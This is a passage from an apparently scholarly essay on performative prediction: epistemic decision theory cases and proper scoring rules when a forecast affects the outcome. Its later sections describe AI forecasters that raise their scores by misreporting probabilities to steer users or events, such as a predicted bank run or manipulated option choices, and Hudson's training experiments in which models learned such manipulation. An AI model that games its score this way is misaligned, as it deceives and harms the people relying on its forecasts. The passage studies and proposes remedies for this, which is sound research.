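They come apart in *Leap*. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him, so that a credence of $x$ in success gives him a chance of exactly $x$. Every credence is now a fixed point. But his expected error is

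$$x(1-x)^2 + (1-x)x^2 = x(1-x),$$

which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at one half. Greaves describes a pull in both directions. A Bob who is certain, either way, will turn out to be perfectly accurate, whereas a Bob at one half will be off by one half whatever happens. Yet one half is also exactly the right credence for someone whose chance is one half.

*Imps* is the hardest case for the view that accuracy is what matters. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out to play with probability $1 - x/2$. Suppose she matches her credences about the ten to that probability. Her total expected error is then

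$$(1-x)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{x}{2}\Big(1-\frac{x}{2}\Big) = 1 + 3x - \frac{3x^2}{2}.$$

If she believes her eyes, $x = 1$ and her total error is 2.5, because each summerhouse child then has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out, she predicts all ten correctly, and her total error is 1. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

The size of the bribe depends on how many other children there are. With three, Emily does best to believe what she sees. With exactly four, her total error is 1 whatever she believes, and with five or more she minimizes it by disbelieving what she sees. Konek and Levinstein note that the measure of accuracy affects which bribes work, but that for any measure somebody could construct a case where a bribe works. The same incentive could arise for a predictor that reports many quantities and is scored on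 the total. A traffic service with data showing that a main road is open might score better by reporting it closed, if diverting drivers made ten other roads easy to forecast.

In all three cases credence affects the outcome causally, so evidential and causal choice agree. They disagree in Greaves's *Embezzlement* case. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague, who is very good at predicting what Charlie will believe, had access to some informative files before she read them. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be $x$, there is a chance of $x$ that he scrambled the files by tossing a coin for each statement and negating the statement if the coin landed heads. Charlie has now read the files and must settle her credences in his guilt and in the statements.

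Suppose there are ten statements and the colleague's predictions are always right. If Charlie's credence in the colleague's guilt is $x$, each statement is true with probability $1 - x/2$, so her expected errors are the same as Emily's. Evidential choice therefore tells Charlie to deny the colleague's guilt, since her denying it would be evidence that the files are intact. Causal choice tells her to believe he is guilty, because he has already scrambled the files or left them alone, and nothing she believes today can change that. This is an epistemic counterpart of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already decided whether to put money in a sealed box based on its prediction of the player's choice.

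Causal choice must be combined with ratifiability to determine what Charlie should believe about the statements. If she starts out thinking he is as likely to have scrambled the files as not, the causal formula gives each statement a credence of 0.75. But once she is certain of his guilt, she can infer that he foresaw her certainty and scrambled the files, so 0.75 no longer looks right to her. The only ratifiable option is to be certain of his guilt and give each statement a credence of 0.5.

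Greaves finds that a variant of causal decision theory handles most of her cases well, but none of the theories handles Imps. Ratifiability can't help Emily, because she knows from the start what each credence would bring about, and she learns nothing more about that by finding out which one she has chosen. Greaves takes this as evidence of a basic mismatch between the ordinary idea of rational belief and the pursuit of accuracy.

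### Judging a belief by its fit

Konek and Levinstein think defenders of the accuracy view can save it by no longer treating a belief as an act. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An act is good when it changes the world to match what someone wants, as the shopper should match his basket to the list, while a belief, like the detective's record, is good when it matches the world as it is.

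If accuracy is all Emily wants, convincing herself that there is no child is the best thing she can do, but the resulting state of mind is bad, because she can see that other credences would fit the world she is now in much better. Konek and Levinstein hold that only the assessment of her state of mind bears on whether her belief is rational. We can also assess building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary by how much accuracy it would produce, but nobody thinks that respecting the sister's privacy is a failure of epistemic rationality. Konek and Levinstein likewise regard the question of which credence to adopt for its effects as practical.

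Their test is whether a person ought, given her evidence, to prefer a different set of credences to her own. Her evidence includes what her credences are and how they affect the world. In Promotion, if Alice's credence is 0.2, she knows that her chance of promotion is 0.8 and so prefers a credence of 0.8. If her credence is 0.8, she prefers 0.2 for the same reason. She passes the test only if her credence is 0.5. In Imps, Emily passes only if she believes that the child is there and gives each of the other ten a credence of 0.5.

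The test needs one change to work in Imps. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and estimates her error using her own credences. She is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, so she expects to be perfectly accurate. To avoid this, Konek and Levinstein require her to use the objective chances whenever she knows them, even when her credences differ from them. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, since one could also bribe Emily to have false beliefs about the chances. Developers need this principle less, because they can compare a predictor's reports with what happened.

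Most people want this verdict on Imps, but it adds 1.5 to Emily's expected error. Konek and Levinstein accept the extra error because they think accuracy has to come about in the right way. They compare taking Emily's bribe to giving your partner socks together with a pill that makes her want socks. The gift matches her desires, but you chose it without considering what she wanted.

Leap is a harder case for Konek and Levinstein, because every credence Bob might have fits the world in which he has it, so all of them pass. If Bob is certain that he will fall, he has nothing to correct, although he could equally well have been certain of getting across, and then he would have. Konek and Levinstein say that epistemic rationality rules out some states of belief but does not prescribe what to do. That position is defensible for belief, but someone who has to choose a report, as in the bank run,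 still has several candidates and no way to rank them.

Sometimes the list is empty, as in a version of Promotion that Konek and Levinstein describe. The boss will certainly promote Alice if her credence is below one half, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she ought to prefer a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept that she cannot be rational, and blame the world for it. The hospital with the abrupt cutoff for follow-up care was in the same position.

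Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion from cases like this. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* discusses a version in which a handstand will succeed if and only if your credence in success is at most one half. Caie would recommend a credence of one half that you will succeed and 0 that you will fail, even though these don't add up to one. You then succeed, and your total squared error is 0.25, whereas the lowest possible total for credences that add up to one is 0.5. A predictor that gives an event and its opposite separate scores, with nothing forcing them to add up to one, could lower its loss in the same way.

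### Carr's objection

Carr mainly criticises the formula philosophers have used to argue that rational belief maximises expected accuracy. The formula weights states as Savage did, ignoring any effect of the belief, so it scores each credence even in worlds where nobody has it. She tests the formula on a case like Leap. A yoga teacher who is always right tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it.

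Suppose your credence in success is now one half, and you consider becoming certain. You know that if you do, you will succeed and your belief will be exactly right. But the standard formula also counts the worlds where the handstand fails, which have half of your current credence, and in those worlds a credence of 1 has a squared error of 1. The formula therefore gives certainty an expected error of 0.5, and gives staying at one half an expected error of 0.25. It ranks a belief you know would be exactly right below one you know would be off by a half.

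Carr argues that this quantity isn't the accuracy anyone should expect from her own beliefs. Its defenders can switch to causal or evidential expected accuracy, which do capture the aim of having true beliefs. But they then have to require certainty about the handstand, one way or the other, and give up the rule that people should update their credences by conditioning on what they learn. Keeping the standard formula preserves that rule, but they lose their explanation of why anyone should follow it.

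Carr prefers to keep the rule because she thinks rational belief follows the evidence, which differs from pursuing accuracy. The teacher's statement is symmetrical between success and failure, so it would be strange if it supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but no degree of confidence in between. A person might also have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that she tends to stay uncertain in such situations, and it would be odd if she had to ignore that evidence to be rational.

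Konek and Levinstein answer Carr's objection by saying that the rules of rational belief are meant to achieve accuracy by fitting credences to the world, not by every possible route. That answer is coherent, but it concedes much of what Carr says. Someone whose goal was to be as accurate as possible would have no reason to care how they achieved it. So if Konek and Levinstein are right, rational belief is not simply a matter of pursuing accuracy.

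Carr takes a more definite position on Leap than they do. On Carr's view, someone whose credence was one half given the teacher's information should stay at one half. Every other credence would be equally self-consistent, but her past opinions determine which one she should have. Carr does not discuss Imps, but Emily's evidence that there is a child in front of her is as strong as evidence can be, and the bribe isn't evidence against it. So if belief should follow the evidence, Emily should refuse the bribe.

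Carr points out, though, that the standard formula allows people to be mistaken about their own credences. Suppose Emily is certain that she sees a child but thinks there is an even chance that her credence in this is 0. She would give each summerhouse child a credence of 0.75, although the true chance is one half. Under the standard formula, she would not expect any other credences to be better. Konek and Levinstein rule this out by assuming that people know what their credences are. A predictor whose reports affect outcomes likewise needs accurate information about what it will report, because it can't otherwise account for the report's effect.

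### How the two assessments match the optimum and the fixed point

Neither Konek and Levinstein nor Carr connects these arguments with performative prediction, but the definitions match closely. As before, $f(p)$ is the chance of the event, here after a credence of $p$. Let $E(p,q)$ be the expected squared error of a credence $q$ when the event has chance $f(p)$. This is the decoupled performative risk for a single probability.

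If we judge a belief as an act, we choose $p$ to minimise $E(p,p)$, so the belief's effect on the world counts towards its score. The minimiser is the performative optimum. To judge the belief as a state, in Konek and Levinstein's sense, we hold the world fixed at $f(p)$ and ask whether any other $q$ would have a lower error there. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best $q$ is $f(p)$, and the credences that pass are the fixed points of $f$.

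The table gives both verdicts for the cases in which credence affects the outcome causally.

| Case | Chance after credence x | Best as an act | Expected error | Fits its own world | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Leap | x | 0 or 1 | 0 | Every credence | x(1 − x) |
| Imps | 1 for the visible child, 1 − x/2 for each of the ten | 0 for the visible child, 1 for the rest | 1 | 1 for the visible child, 1/2 for the rest | 2.5 |
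| Promotion with an abrupt boss | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | None | – |

Leap is an extreme version of the biased coin, where overstating the chance of heads helped up to a point. In Leap, the chance always changes to match Bob's credence, so he can overstate it without worsening the fit between the two, and can remove all the uncertainty.

Retraining corresponds here to a person who keeps moving to the credences she would prefer in her present world. Alice would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Bob would stay wherever he started. An Emily who had taken the bribe would notice the child and move her credence in it to 1, while still expecting all ten others to play. On average only half of them would then come out, so her expected error would rise from 1 to 5. She would then correct her credences about the ten, and her expected error would settle at 2.5. She is right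 at each step that the new credences fit her present world better, but she ends up with more than twice the error she started with.

"Holding the world fixed" can also mean holding it as it would be if the person had no credence at all. For the bank's applicant, this gives the counterfactual forecast of 12%. Konek and Levinstein mean the world in which the person already has the belief, which gives the fixed point of 16.7%. A designer who wants a predictor to describe the world without trying to influence it has to specify which of these worlds it should describe.

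### Copies, and people who see the report coming

If a predictor affects outcomes only through people who read its reports, causal and evidential choice give the same answer. They can differ when a report is correlated with something it doesn't cause, as in Embezzlement. Copies of the same model are an obvious source of such correlations.

Suppose ten lenders run identical copies of a predictor, and an applicant borrows a little from each. Her chance of default is $0.10 + 0.4\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the ten reports. Each copy chooses its report to minimize expected squared loss. Under evidential choice, a copy treats its own report as evidence of what the others will report. Since all ten reports will be the same, the copy faces the same problem as the single bank and reports 0%. The applicant's chance of default and the copy's expected loss are then both 0.10.

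A copy that reasons causally treats the other nine reports as fixed, since its own report has no effect on them. Its report alone moves the chance of default only a tenth as much as all ten moving together, so it gains much less from understating the risk. If the others report $q$, its best report is $(0.16 + 0.72q)/1.84$. The only report that is still best when all ten copies make it is one seventh, or 14.3%. The borrower then defaults with probability 15.7%, and the expected loss is 0.133. With more lenders, each copy has less influence and the causal answer moves towards the fixed point of 16.7%. A large population of causal reasoners would therefore make nearly correct forecasts, whereas evidential reasoners would all understate the risk, which would lower the chance of default.

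People who anticipate a report create the same kind of correlation. An applicant who expects a low score might take out an expensive loan elsewhere before the bank has run its model, which makes her more likely to default. The score comes too late to cause that loan, so causal choice ignores the loan, just as it ignores the possibility that Charlie's colleague has already scrambled the files. Evidential choice counts the loan in favour of a low score, because applicants who get low scores will mostly have been expecting them.

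The disagreement shrinks if the act is choosing a model rather than making a single report. A developer who picks the parameters for all ten lenders causes all ten reports, and if applicants learn how the model behaves, she also causes what they do in anticipation. Even under causal decision theory, she would choose the model that reports 0% if she only wanted to minimize loss. Performative risk includes these effects because the choice of model causes them. Whether a trained predictor would reason about its own report or about the policy that produces it is a separate question. The answer affects safety measures, because hiding one copy's report from its user does not hide what the other copies report.

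## Rewarding honest forecasts when the forecast matters

Training pushes a predictor towards whatever scores well, so a designer controls it mainly by choosing the score. The designer can't simply tell it to judge its reports by how well they fit the world they create. When a forecast can't affect the outcome, as with the weather, some scores reward the predictor most for reporting what it believes. Most of these scores stop working once the report affects the outcome, and every fix has drawbacks.

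### Scores that reward honesty about the weather

Some sensible-looking rewards encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and she is paid the probability she gave to whatever happens. Her expected pay is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ if she reports 70% but 0.70 if she reports 100%, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic rule gives a forecast $p = (p_1,\dots,p_n)$ the score

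$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

when outcome $i$ happens. For a single event this equals one minus twice the squared loss, so it ranks reports as squared loss does, except that high scores are good. If the event's true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, her expected score is

$$1 - 2q(1-q) - 2(q-p)^2.$$

She can't change $q$, so the report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing when $p = q$.

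The logarithmic rule gives the score $\log p_i$. The negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. The expected score for a single event is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$, whose slope $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$ is zero only at $p = q$. Someone who reports 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

All proper rules share a simple geometry, which Gneiting and Raftery described in 2007. Let $G(q)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability $q$. For a strictly proper rule this curve is shaped like a bowl, and, where it is smooth, the expected score of a report $p$ is

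$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)(q-p).$$

This is the height at $q$ of the straight line that touches the bowl at $p$. The bowl lies above all such lines, so at any $q$ the highest line is the one that touches it there. Under the quadratic rule, the bowl is 1 high at both ends and 0.5 high in the middle, because near-certain events are easier to forecast. A weather forecaster can't exploit this difference in height, but when the true probability is $f(p)$, a new report changes both the line and the point at which we read its height, and the forecaster can gain by moving that point towards an end of the bowl.

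The choice of scoring rule also determines which errors are penalized most heavily. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), every bounded proper scoring rule matches the payoff of someone who uses the forecast to choose the best action in some decision problem.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked which reports a forecaster would make if it knew the response map and wanted the highest expected score. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

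$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the fixed points. The scores below are calculated from this formula and the quadratic rule.

| Report | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
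| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its best expected score by reporting a 100% chance of a run, which overstates the danger by more than five percentage points and very likely destroys the bank. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 100% is too risky, but the AI's best report is still about 97%, which leads to a run with probability 94%.

Among the correct reports, 10% and 90% tie, as the two extremes did in the earlier bank run, and 60% scores worse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a correct report that lies between other correct reports always scores lower than one of them. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe a similar choice in prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either forecast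 could come true. They point out that asking a predictor to choose the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which people had hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions.

Repeated updating gives a different result for the bank. If the newspaper replaces each report with the frequency of runs that the last one produced, a first report of 55% leads to 53.8%, 52.3%, 50.5% and eventually 10%. A first report of 65% leads to 66.0%, 67.2%, 68.7% and eventually 90%. A report of exactly 60% stays the same, but the slightest disturbance moves it toward 10% or 90%. A newspaper that began with the top-scoring report of 100% would move to 94.6%, then 92.6%, and settle at 90%.

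Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of procedure could be safer than maximising the score, because its final reports are honest and it doesn't select among them for a purpose. They also show that a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and prices serve as forecasts, ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. Still, depositors could lose their savings because someone's first guess was 65% instead of 55%, and the harm to them is the same whether or not the procedure selected that outcome for a purpose.

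### Why the best report is almost never correct

The problem can arise with only one fixed point, as the biased coin showed. For a more extreme case, suppose an event happens with probability $0.03 + 0.95p$ when the report is $p$. The only correct report is 60%, which scores 0.52. A report of 100% makes the event happen 98% of the time and scores 0.96. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a similar response map exists for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point other than complete certainty. Under each of these maps, changing the report changes the event's probability by a smaller amount, and there is no other fixed point, yet some incorrect report scores higher than the correct one.

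For a single probability, the reason is visible in the slope of the expected score. If we put $q = f(p)$ into the tangent-line formula and differentiate, we get

$$\frac{d}{dp}S(p,f(p)) = G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big) + f'(p)\,G'(p).$$

As in the gradient of the performative risk, one term concerns fit and the other, which contains $f'$, concerns steering. At a fixed point the fit term is zero, and the steering term is zero only if the report has no marginal influence there, $f'(p) = 0$, or if $G$ is flat there, $G'(p) = 0$. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, $G$ is flat only at one half, which is why Alice's best credence about her promotion was also correct.

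A small change to the response map usually breaks such coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine drawing the map at random from a smooth family, in which no particular value or slope has a positive probability. The chance that any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is also the best report is then zero. This result doesn't apply to fixed points at 0% or 100%, which can be the best report, as in the example of Bob's leap across the chasm.

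This says nothing about the size of the error, which may be tiny. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 the two terms cancel, so

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The error is therefore the report's influence multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. Let $L$ be the maximum steepness of the response map, so that changing a report by one percentage point changes the event's probability by at most $L$ points. For a single probability, the bounds of Oesterheld and colleagues limit the error to $L/2$ under the quadratic rule and about $0.22L$ under the logarithmic one. If $L$ is below 1, dividing either bound by $1-L$ gives an upper bound on the distance from the report to the only fixed point.

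The quadratic bound is exact in some cases. If an event has probability $0.4 + 0.4p$ when the report is $p$, the correct report is two thirds, but the report with the best expected score is 100%, after which the event happens 80% of the time. This error of 20 points equals the bound of $L/2$. For straight-line maps, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the bounds are tight up to a slope of 0.5. For steeper slopes, the worst error shrinks because the event's probability follows the report so closely that even an extreme report is nearly right.

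Small absolute errors can matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose a disaster has probability $0.016 + 0.2p$ when the predictor reports $p$, so the correct report is 2%. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 0%, so the user sees no risk, although the disaster then happens 1.6% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.9%, roughly half the resulting risk of 1.8%.

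### Buying accuracy with uneven stakes

Since the error depends on $G'/G''$, a designer can shrink it by choosing a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere. With the exponential function $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, the ratio is $1/K$ at every $p$, so the error can't exceed $L/K$. The score is $e^{Kp}(1/K + 1 - p)$ if the event happens and $e^{Kp}(1/K - p)$ if it doesn't. For the event with probability $0.4 + 0.4p$, setting $K = 40$ lowers the best report from 100% to 68.3%, and the event then happens 67.3% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues can use this method to make the error as small as they like when there are two outcomes and a known limit on the report's influence.

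A small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score by an amount proportional to $G''(p)$, which here grows exponentially with $p$. At $K = 40$, an error near two thirds lowers the expected score almost 800 times as much as the same error near one half. Cutting the error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point requires $K = 400$, which raises the ratio to about $10^{29}$. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained on such a score might hardly learn to forecast events whose probability is near one half.

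They also prove that no rule can avoid this if it keeps the error below $\epsilon$ for every map with steepness up to $L$. The slope $G'$ must change by a large enough fraction of itself at every step, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. The unevenness is exponential in $1/\epsilon$, even among middling probabilities, such as those between one quarter and three quarters.

A small error also does not determine which correct forecast the predictor will choose. With $K = 40$ in the bank-run example, the best report is 93.2%, and a run follows with probability 91.9%. Under the mirror-image rule, built from $e^{-Kp}$, the best report is 8.6%, and a run follows with probability 9.5%. Both forecasts are almost accurate, so a designer who picks one of these rules for its accuracy also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank is likely to fail.

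### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, even unlimited stakes aren't enough. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any limit on influence above zero, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. A forecast for three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and $G$ is a bowl above the triangle. An honest forecaster's expected score is the same all along a contour line of the bowl. Suppose the predictor moves its report sideways along a contour, and people respond in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill. The expected score is the height, at the true probabilities, of the plane that touches the bowl at the report. The plane is level along the contour, so to a first approximation the sideways error doesn't lower the score, while the uphill move raises it. With only two outcomes, there is no sideways direction, so every misreport moves up or down the slope.

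The proof works for any proper rule because every such bowl has a stretch of contour that is straight enough. But the error it guarantees is small, about $0.013L$ when influence is weak. Distance here is now the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect rule but doesn't show that every rule must do badly, and it leaves open how much a well-designed rule could improve on the quadratic one.

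Oesterheld and colleagues ran a simulation with five outcomes and the quadratic rule to estimate typical errors. They drew 1,000 response maps of the form $f(p) = Ap$, where each column of the matrix $A$ was a random probability distribution, and computed the best-scoring report and the fixed point for each. The program didn't finish within two minutes for 52 maps, which left 948. The distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities that followed it averaged 0.100, and the middle half of these errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.100 could mean that one outcome's probability is seven percentage points too high and another's is seven too low. The mean distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point was 0.152.

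The errors correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31) and somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even split among the outcomes (0.41). That fits the geometry, since the bowl is steeper away from its centre, so steering gains more there.

These numbers show that large errors don't require a specially constructed response map, but they can't be used to estimate how wrong a deployed predictor would be. Nobody knows whether real populations resemble random matrices. One reason to doubt it is that in this simulation, a confident forecast of one outcome is no more likely to bring about that outcome than any other. The simulated forecaster also knows its own influence exactly, whereas a real one would have to learn it. And a linear map of this kind almost always has a single fixed point, so the simulation doesn't cover cases where the forecaster chooses between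 several, such as a sound bank and a failed one.

### Forecasts of each option

A user choosing between options A and B can ask how likely success is under each, rather than simply asking "Will this succeed?", and then pick one. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through her choice, they can't change what would happen under either option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, therefore proposes using such conditional forecasts to avoid performative prediction.

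However, the forecaster can still influence the outcome through the user's choice. Suppose that option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance, and that the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster gets a quadratic score for the option she picks. If it reports honestly, she picks A and its expected score is 0.52. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, she picks B and its expected score rises to 0.82, while her chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The forecaster isn't penalized for lying about A because she never tries A.

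Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the user always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix the problem for a single forecaster. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) traces the failure to missing data. The user makes only one decision, so she sees an outcome from only one of the distributions she asked about.

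A forecaster may have other reasons to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must choose between solar and wind energy. It consults a market that pays each expert for how much her forecast improves on the previous one. The current forecasts put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns zero because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Solar and wind are about equally hard to predict here, but she gains by steering the company to the option whose forecast she improved.

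### Choosing at random

To fix this, Chen and colleagues have the user give every option some chance of being taken, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option she took. If $R(a)$ is the probability of taking option $a$ and $S$ is the ordinary score for the forecast about that option, the forecaster gets $S/R(a)$ with probability $R(a)$. The probabilities cancel, so its expected score is the sum of the expected ordinary scores for all the options. The forecaster can still influence the choice but gains nothing by doing so.

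In the example, suppose the user takes the option with the higher forecast nine times in ten. An honest forecaster expects a total score of $0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34$. If it lowers its forecast for A to 5%, its expected score for A drops to $-0.085$ and its total to 0.735. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry proportionally more weight.

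This makes the user's decisions worse. In the example, her chance of success is 55% instead of 60%. She could take the worse option only once in a thousand times, but then the forecaster's score on those occasions is a thousand times as large, and a model learning from such rare, large rewards needs far more data. Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen, because a forecaster has no incentive to be accurate about an option that nobody will ever try. If one option is a drug that might kill the patient, somebody must sometimes get it. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and a forecaster that expects them to back out has no reason to be honest about the drug.

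The method is better suited to software that makes many low-stakes choices. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) used such inverse-probability scores to train forecasting agents on simulated problems where a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of the one it chose.

### Paying the forecaster in shares

Another approach is to let the forecaster benefit when the user does. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a forecaster that recommends an option and predicts its result, and a user who always follows the recommendation. If the forecaster owns a share of the user's project, it earns more when the project does better, so it recommends the best option.

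A fixed share gives no incentive to predict accurately, but a price list does. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let the price of shares rise as the forecaster buys more, so that $m$ shares cost $m^2/2$ in total. For a project with expected value $\mu$, the forecaster expects to make

$$m\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2,$$

which is highest when $m = \mu$. It buys 0.6 of a share if it recommends A and expects a profit of 0.18. If it recommends B, it buys 0.1 of a share and expects 0.005. It therefore recommends A, and the size of its purchase tells the user that A's chance of success is 60%. The user never has to take a worse option, and she doesn't have to reward the forecaster more for some probabilities than for others by an astronomical factor.

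Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for this setting amounts to giving or selling shares at prices that don't depend on the recommendation. Such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option, not about anything else in its outcome. A bonus for correctly predicting the spread of outcomes would favour options with predictable outcomes. In their example, an excellent option has $m$ equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. Under a quadratic score, an honest forecaster gets $1/m$ for recommending the excellent option and 1 for recommending the bad one. This limit doesn't matter when the only outcomes are success and failure, since the expected value is then the probability of success, but it would be much more restrictive for a hospital that wants to know the risk of each side effect.

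The user also has to put a value on every outcome in advance. Hudson regards this as the main weakness, because it is difficult to specify what people want and an outcome might change the user's values or her ability to report them. A forecaster paid in shares deliberately chooses its effects to serve the values the user wrote down. If there are several experts, the user must also prevent them from selling shares short, since an expert who did so would profit from the project's failure.

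### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. With $n$ forecasters, and $a$ the option that the user takes, forecaster $i$ gets

$$s(p_{i,a}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_{j,a}),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper score for the forecast about $a$. The scores always add up to zero. An option with an easily predicted outcome raises everyone's ordinary score, so the gain cancels when each forecaster subtracts the average score of its rivals.

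In Hudson's basic version, the user is optimistic and picks the option with the highest single forecast from any forecaster. If two forecasters are both honest about A and B, she picks A and both score 0. If one of them talks A down to 5%, she still goes by the other's forecast and picks A, and the liar expects to score $-0.605$. If both talk A down, she picks B and both score 0, but either could have expected to gain 0.605 by telling the truth. Exaggerating B also fails, because if one forecaster claims that B succeeds 90% of the time, the user picks B and an honest rival expects to gain 1.28. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report, all of them are honest about the best option and the user takes it.

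The proof covers only the option the user takes. Forecasts for the other options can be badly wrong because they are never scored. In this example, both forecasters could put B's chance of success anywhere below 60% and neither would have a reason to change. Hudson shows that making the choice partly random fixes this. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, the random choice can exclude options the user would never accept, so the user gets honest forecasts for every option she might take and never has to try the lethal drug.

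Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, and concludes that the incentive is very unlikely to arise by accident. This result doesn't apply to the shares method, which treats good and bad outcomes differently.

Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's influence only if the options are described in enough detail. Hudson's example is a professor who asks how much she would enjoy each of several nearby restaurants. A forecast that she won't enjoy one of them might lead her to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. She could instead list every dish at every restaurant, but the list might become enormous. Hudson shows that she can search it by repeatedly splitting the options in half and asking about each half, so a thousand options need about ten comparisons. She could also use just one comparison, by asking a forecaster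 which option she will choose and then comparing that option with all the rest.

The evidence that this works in training comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson let the training gradient run through each forecast's effect on the simulated user's choice, which gave the models every opportunity to learn manipulation. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy about actions in general improved at first, then became much worse. This decline reinforced itself because the worse a forecast was, the more the model gained by steering the user away from that action. The user's utility levelled off. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and utility both kept rising.

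In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training one against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the gradient through the user's choice. The manipulation fell faster and further when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts from the same model, and trained it on those.

The toy experiments avoid a problem that arises with copies, because Hudson's training method treats the rival's forecast as fixed while it updates the model. A model that reasoned evidentially about an exact copy of itself would expect the copy to make the same report. Both would then score 0 whatever the model reported, so the rule would give it no reason to be honest.

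The theorems also assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Some users won't want to ignore the less favourable forecast, so Hudson also proves a version for two forecasters in which the user averages their forecasts. Suppose that both know A's chance is 60%, but only the first knows that B's is 10%, and the second honestly reports 50%. If the first reports 0% for A and 12% for B, the averages are 30% for A and 31% for B. The user picks B, and the first forecaster expects to beat its rival by 0.32, whereas it could have expected no advantage if the user had picked A. It has the same motive as the last expert in the energy market. Hudson leaves the theory of unequal information to future work, but notes that models with partly different information showed no such dishonesty in the version with two different forecasts.

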